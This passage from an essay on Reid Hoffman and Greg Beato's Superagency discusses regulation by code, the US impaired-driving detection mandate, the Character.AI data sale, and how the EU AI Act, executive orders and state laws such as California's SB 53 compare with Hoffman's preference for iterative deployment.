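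Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They later opposed the company's planned auction. According to California, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the company was offering chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and the risk scores it had given to users it flagged. Its privacy policy had said that it did not sell personal information. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026) counts 41 states and the District of Columbia among the objectors. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the only bidder named before the auction had existed for one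 day when the company picked it.

Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would continue and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. This is better than the states had feared, and a buyer who keeps the service running differs from a data broker. But the data of adults who confided in a chatbot will go to a buyer they did not choose.

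Even if the entire price were assigned to the adult American accounts, it would come to about $1.70 per account. A user whose conversations were exposed could lose a marriage or a job. The auction didn't account for that loss, and users depended on state officials to raise it. Under Ostrom's kind of commons, users would have had a say in the rules for a sale before the company ran out of money.

### What the book adds to "code is law"

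Hoffman and Beato's argument about software starts from *The Law of the Horse*, in which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) identifies four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture here means the way people have built the physical or digital world. Drunk drivers, for example, risk legal punishment, their friends' disapproval and higher insurance prices, and a breath-testing lock can stop the engine from starting. In cyberspace the architecture is code, so whoever writes the software also regulates the people who use it.

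Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, explains why rules built into software deserve separate treatment. A driver can ignore a road sign, and a police officer can choose not to enforce it, but software applies its rule automatically and immediately. The people bound by the rule may also be unable to see it, and the software can fail suddenly.

The book's eighth chapter, "Law Is Code", extends this argument from websites to the physical world. In passages that readers have quoted on Goodreads, Hoffman and Beato predict that AI devices will increasingly "shape, nudge, automate, dictate, and even preordain" people's choices. They expect lawsuits and new legislation about law as code, the idea that software or devices can be built to enforce legal rules. They think public attitudes will matter a great deal, especially if government agencies impose "AI-driven mechanisms of perfect control".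 They also want more legislators who understand engineering.

Rules built into software have older, physical counterparts. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, mentions that West Germany made steering locks compulsory to prevent car theft. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (2025) warns against exaggerating how new such controls are for legal theory. AI does let these controls assess people's condition or conduct, whereas a steering lock only checks for a key.

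An old American seat-belt rule supports *Superagency*'s point about public attitudes. Federal safety rules led carmakers to fit many 1974 models with a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. The device addressed a real danger, but drivers hated it, and before the end of 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it.

### The car that checks its driver

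Congress later went further in Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law, which requires NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers. According to Blaze Media, the law cites 10,142 deaths from alcohol-impaired driving in 2019. The definition The Autopian quotes allows a system to monitor how someone drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both. In each case, the system must work passively, without requiring the driver to blow into a tube, and must be able to "prevent or limit" the car's operation.

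Oxford Law Blogs (2023) places such devices at the far end of a range that starts with a dashboard speed warning. Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe (2016) studied alcohol locks, which are also at that end, and found that states requiring them for everyone convicted of drunk driving had about 15% fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes than otherwise expected. The 2021 mandate, however, would apply to everyone who buys a new car, not only to people who have already broken the law.

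This makes false alarms very important. Suppose one trip in 1,000 has a drunk driver, and a detector catches 99% of drunk drivers while wrongly stopping one sober driver in 1,000. In a million trips, it would stop 990 drunk drivers and 999 sober ones. The device would still save many lives, and most of the sober drivers would only be delayed, but some would be trying to reach a hospital or escape a fire.

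Supporters expected the technology to be ready, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2024) quoted the head of an industry coalition who was confident that its alcohol sensor would meet the law's deadline. NHTSA missed its own November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Trinko, in *The Pitfalls of Government-Mandated Car Kill Switches*, objects that cars should not enforce the law. Slashdot's *US Congress Fails to Repeal 'Kill Switch' for Cars Mandate* reports that the mandate survived a repeal attempt in January 2026. That July, Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) told readers not to expect such a device in the next year's cars.

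The mandate is also in tension with Hoffman's view that most software companies should not have to prove they are safe before they act. A car that checks its driver before every journey applies something like this precautionary principle to ordinary people. Hoffman could defend the difference by pointing to thousands of actual deaths a year rather than speculative harms, but those deaths are little evidence about any particular driver.

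### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

A speed limit ought to be easier to automate than a rule about drunkenness, which is hard for a machine to judge. Lisa Shay and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed on a real commute of about an hour and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue tickets based on the recording. They told one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent, and they gave a third group a more detailed specification.

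For the same drive, the programs that followed the letter of the law issued hundreds of tickets on average, while those that followed its intent issued one or two. If a car travels at 57 miles an hour in a 55 zone for five minutes, and a sensor records its speed every second, one program could count 300 offences. Another could count the five minutes as a single offence, and one that allowed a five-mile-an-hour margin would count none.

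Nobody had made these choices when the legislature set the limit, because police officers and judges could make them case by case. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) calls it a false ideal to expect AI to perfect legal rules until they give a single correct answer in every case. The experiment shows the same problem in a rule that consists of one number. Having more coders in government, as Hoffman and Beato demand, would help officials notice such choices but not determine which choice is right. A detailed specification is also effectively a new law, which the public should be able to read and contest.

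### Should people be able to break the law?

Perfect enforcement would also take away the officer's freedom to let someone go. Jonathan Zittrain raised this problem in his 2008 book on the internet's future. H2O's teaching guide *The Future of the Internet* summarises his worry that enforcement through code can be very useful but may be "too heavy a touch". Stanford CIS (2010) complained that scholars had written relatively little about the dangers of regulating through code.

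Building laws into software could make bad ones last longer. In 1998 police in Texas arrested two men for having sex with each other. The men challenged the law, and in 2003 the Supreme Court struck down all such laws in the country. If software had prevented the act, there would have been no arrest and no test case. People also change their minds about a law when they see neighbours break it without harming anybody, as many Americans did with marijuana.

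Strict enforcement can help get a bad law changed when it produces penalties. Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. A speed camera that fines senators and surgeons along with everyone else may create more pressure for reform than a police force that mostly stops people with little influence. This defence of strict enforcement is much weaker for software that makes an offence impossible, because people may not know what they would otherwise have done.

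The best argument for automation is that human discretion is often unfair. *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects Citations and Fines for Speeding* (Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared Florida police records with location data from Lyft drivers. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to receive a speeding ticket when travelling at the same speed. A speed camera does not respond to race in that way, and it cannot let a driver off with a warning out of personal sympathy.

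Automation can still reproduce unfairness, depending on where officials use it. ProPublica reported in 2022 that Chicago's traffic cameras had ticketed households in mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes at about twice the rate of those in white areas, partly because of differences in the roads. A detector in every new car would avoid the placement problem, but it could still make more mistakes with some drivers than others. Regulators would need to publish its error rates for different groups before requiring it.

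Rules built into software could also leave room for discretion. A car that locks out drunk drivers might let the driver override the lock in an emergency and record the override so that a court could examine it later. Drivers could then still explain themselves or challenge the rule, but some drunk drivers would be able to drive. The records would also be another store of sensitive data, and the statutory definition of the technology does not settle whether the driver, the carmaker or the police would control them.

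## How do the book's positions compare with the laws and orders governments adopted?

Hoffman would want an AI law that lets companies release products without approval, penalises measured harms, relies on audits, and changes as evidence comes in. The table shows whether the main measures adopted or proposed since 2023 meet those four tests.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Approval before release? | Measured harm? | Audits? | Open to revision? |
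|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | No, but developers of the largest must notify | No | Internal or outside testing | Yes, officials can change thresholds |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Usually self-certification | No | Outside checks for some products | Yes, amended in July 2026 |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes, by any president |
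| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | No, but a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Partly | Yearly | Yes, by a state board |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | No | Yes, with yearly reviews from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | No | No | No | Yes, by amendment |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Replaced before it took effect | No | No | Self-assessment | Yes, postponed and then replaced |

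No measure in the table requires developers to get government permission before releasing a general-purpose model. None includes Hoffman's main proposal, a published fee that rises with the harm.

### Europe's tiers

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets detailed duties for high-risk uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Chatbots must tell users that they are not human, and deepfakes need labels. The Act adds no new duties for most other software.

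The high-risk tier comes closest to the precautionary principle, because a company must assess and document its system before selling it, whether or not the system has hurt anyone. The company usually certifies its own system, as American carmakers do with their cars. Outside bodies mostly check products that already required outside review, including many medical devices.

For medicine, Hoffman wants a quite different approach, a "safe harbor" that would legally protect companies whose AI medical assistants remind users that they are not doctors. He asked for it in January 2026, in Masters of Scale's *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, and said that regulators can work out an acceptable number of errors only after people start using the assistants. That is partly true, but researchers can count many errors beforehand by testing an assistant on old cases. A safe harbor would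 also weaken the liability rule he proposed in 2023, under which a company pays for mistakes it could easily have prevented.

The EU has now postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in technical standards and national arrangements. Rules for uses such as hiring were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Those for AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The delay supports Hoffman's complaint about rules written too early, at least on timing. It is weaker evidence against the duties themselves, since the EU kept most of them.

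Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has also banned companies from selling AI systems in the EU that are meant to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers acted after "nudification" apps had spread, which is the order Hoffman recommends, but the people in the images were harmed while lawmakers waited for evidence. Hoffman had suggested in the January interview that children might need more protection, and criticised Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised images of children.

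### Europe's rules for the largest models

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page says officials must update that threshold when technology makes it outdated.

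Developers of these larger models must also test them against deliberate misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers. Developers must begin testing before the first release, but they can do it internally, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) points out, so they don't have to ask permission.

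The Commission gained power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Withdrawal is a strong power, but it applies after release, so it fits Hoffman's preference for correction better than a licence would.

Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had compared the EU to a football referee in talking to several European leaders. He added that people don't like referees much, and that Western countries could not harmonise their rules until Europe accepted that innovation means some things will go wrong. The comparison leaves out why football has referees. It also understates Europe's influence, since foreign developers must follow the EU's rules to sell there. Most developers of the most advanced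 models have signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting their duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### Biden's order and Trump's replacement

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial readiness, to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training plans, security and safety-test results. That December, Fortune quoted Hoffman calling the order a "very good start" and "exactly the kind of approach we should be taking" to critical technologies.

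Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Days later, Hoffman told the Council that the order had been "very well developed and handled". He praised officials for bringing in the leading laboratories and pressing them on the main risks. But in the same week, he agreed that it was time to ease Biden-era technology regulation.

Those answers are compatible. The interviewer, Michael Liedtke of the Associated Press, had asked about technology in general. His article, *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (2025), also quotes Hoffman's complaint that Biden's administration was "so negative on crypto". But Hoffman did not name a rule he wanted to remove, so his agreement is little evidence of his position on AI.

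Hoffman also predicted that the vast majority of the companies would keep up the practices in Biden's order anyway, because the practices were good. If so, the order placed little extra burden on those companies. But a legal duty matters most for developers who would otherwise skip the tests, and his prediction does not cover them.

Trump signed a replacement for Biden's order on 23 January. It made American dominance in AI the goal, directed officials to find and undo actions under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal, and called for an action plan within 180 days. It placed no safety duties on developers, which goes further than Hoffman would, since he wants every developer to have a safety plan. The federal government had dropped the reporting he praised, and Biden's order had never required the prior approval he opposes.

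### California, New York and Colorado

California came closer to restricting releases. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to get an outside audit every year. It also would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people use them.

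Hoffman defended the veto of SB 1047 at a conference shortly afterwards. VentureBeat reported that he preferred the White House's approach of seeking voluntary commitments before writing specific rules, and quoted his objection to "vague, uncertain penalties and uncertain evaluations". He was right about the evaluations, because nobody had settled how a developer could show that a risk was reasonable. But the penalties were clearer than he suggested. For violations that caused serious harm, the bill capped them at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and at 30% for repeat violations. The bill also included the kind of audit Hoffman recommended to the Council about three months later.

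Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasised transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based his next bill on their findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the law's obligations as disclosure, reporting and transparency.

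SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who reveal dangers.

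"Precautionary" is a poor description of this law. A developer does not have to prove that its model is safe. It could comply while openly accepting more risk than its rivals do, as long as it follows its published framework and does not mislead anyone about it. The word also poorly describes Biden's order, which asked companies for information and let them decide whether to release their models.

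SB 53 moved towards Hoffman's position by leaving out the ban on risky releases, but away from it by dropping an audit requirement. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030, a date meant to give what a California State Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

New York followed a similar path. Its legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

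Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 required reasonable care and yearly impact assessments to guard against discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that mainly gives people notice and explanations of automated decisions, starting in January 2027. The change is a retreat from advance regulation, and Hoffman could fairly count it as a move toward his position.

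### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3×10^26 operations, at a steady rate over 90 days, and plans to sell it in Europe and California. The model passes the EU threshold of 10^25 operations on day 3 and the 10^26 threshold in both Biden's order and SB 53 on day 30.

In Europe, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Because it planned the run, the deadline could fall before training starts. The procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page allows the company to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but this would be hard to show for a model 30 times over the threshold. The company must then test the model and address the risks before release, and report serious incidents afterwards. The maximum fine would be $60 million, or 3% of its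 turnover.

Biden's order would have required reports on the training, on how the company protected the model's weights, and on its safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under SB 53's second threshold, only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million count as "large", according to the law firm ZwillGen. This company does, so it must publish its framework and, alongside the model, a transparency report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from using its models internally. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for this company. A developer with revenue of $400 million would not need a framework, but would still have to publish a simpler transparency report and report incidents.

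Hoffman's scheme would let a company release a model without approval, then charge it for any measured harm that followed. SB 53 would be much like this scheme if it added audits and a schedule of fees.

A computing threshold is easy to check but only loosely related to harm. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. The Commission can reduce this problem by adding a smaller model to the systemic-risk group if it is as capable as the largest ones, but officials must first notice the model.

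California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of greater catastrophic risk, so an AI agent's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not count. Iterative deployment depends on learning from small failures like that one, so Hoffman has good reason to want a lower reporting threshold.

### Who should write the rules?

Hoffman's theory can be used to argue for or against preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws. A company that must comply with 50 states' laws could spend money on lawyers that it might have spent on safety. But states can also try different rules and copy the ones that work, which applies iterative deployment to law.

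The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a long freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump took another approach on 11 December 2025, issuing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened some of the broadband funding for states that have them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to follow SB 53.

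In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed an AI bill in the House. Their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audits resemble Hoffman's idea and would have gone beyond anything in SB 53. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

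According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, September 2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to remain after those elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Hoffman took no side on preemption at the Council. When audience member Maryum Saifee asked what guardrails states and cities might try, he described his measurement scheme. An open letter of July 2026 urged policymakers to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, names the investor Vinod Khosla and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark among its more than 200 signatories, but does not name Hoffman.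 The letter was general enough that Hoffman could have agreed with it, and his September essay went further by applauding a call for government safety requirements.

### Evidence, predictions and the case for acting early

Most claims about the effects of these measures are still predictions. SB 1047 and Colorado's original act never applied, so nobody can measure how much innovation they would have prevented or how many people they would have protected. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have made reporting routine. SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months.

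The EU bases its admission that compliance is a heavier burden than expected on experience with the parts of the Act that already apply and on consultations with the people affected. In the Act's favor, the Commission says it has held technical discussions with developers since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks. This is a regulator's account of its own work, and it doesn't show that the discussions prevented any harm.

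The postponements are awkward for Hoffman as well as for the EU. Governments cannot learn from a rule until it takes effect. If companies should release imperfect AI and correct it, legislators have a similar reason to try modest rules early and amend them.

The best case for advance rules is that Hoffman's scheme depends on information developers have little reason to volunteer. Officials cannot set a fee for a harm they know nothing about. Rules that require testing and reporting give officials that information before a serious accident, and the rules apply to careless companies as well as careful ones. Testing and reporting also cost little compared with training one of the largest models.

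This case is strongest for the largest general-purpose models, whose worst harms no fee could cover. It is weaker for many uses in the EU's high-risk tier, where Hoffman's method might work well. Unfair loan refusals, for instance, are common enough to measure, and a lender can usually compensate the applicant. Yet the EU wrote some of its most detailed advance rules for uses like these.
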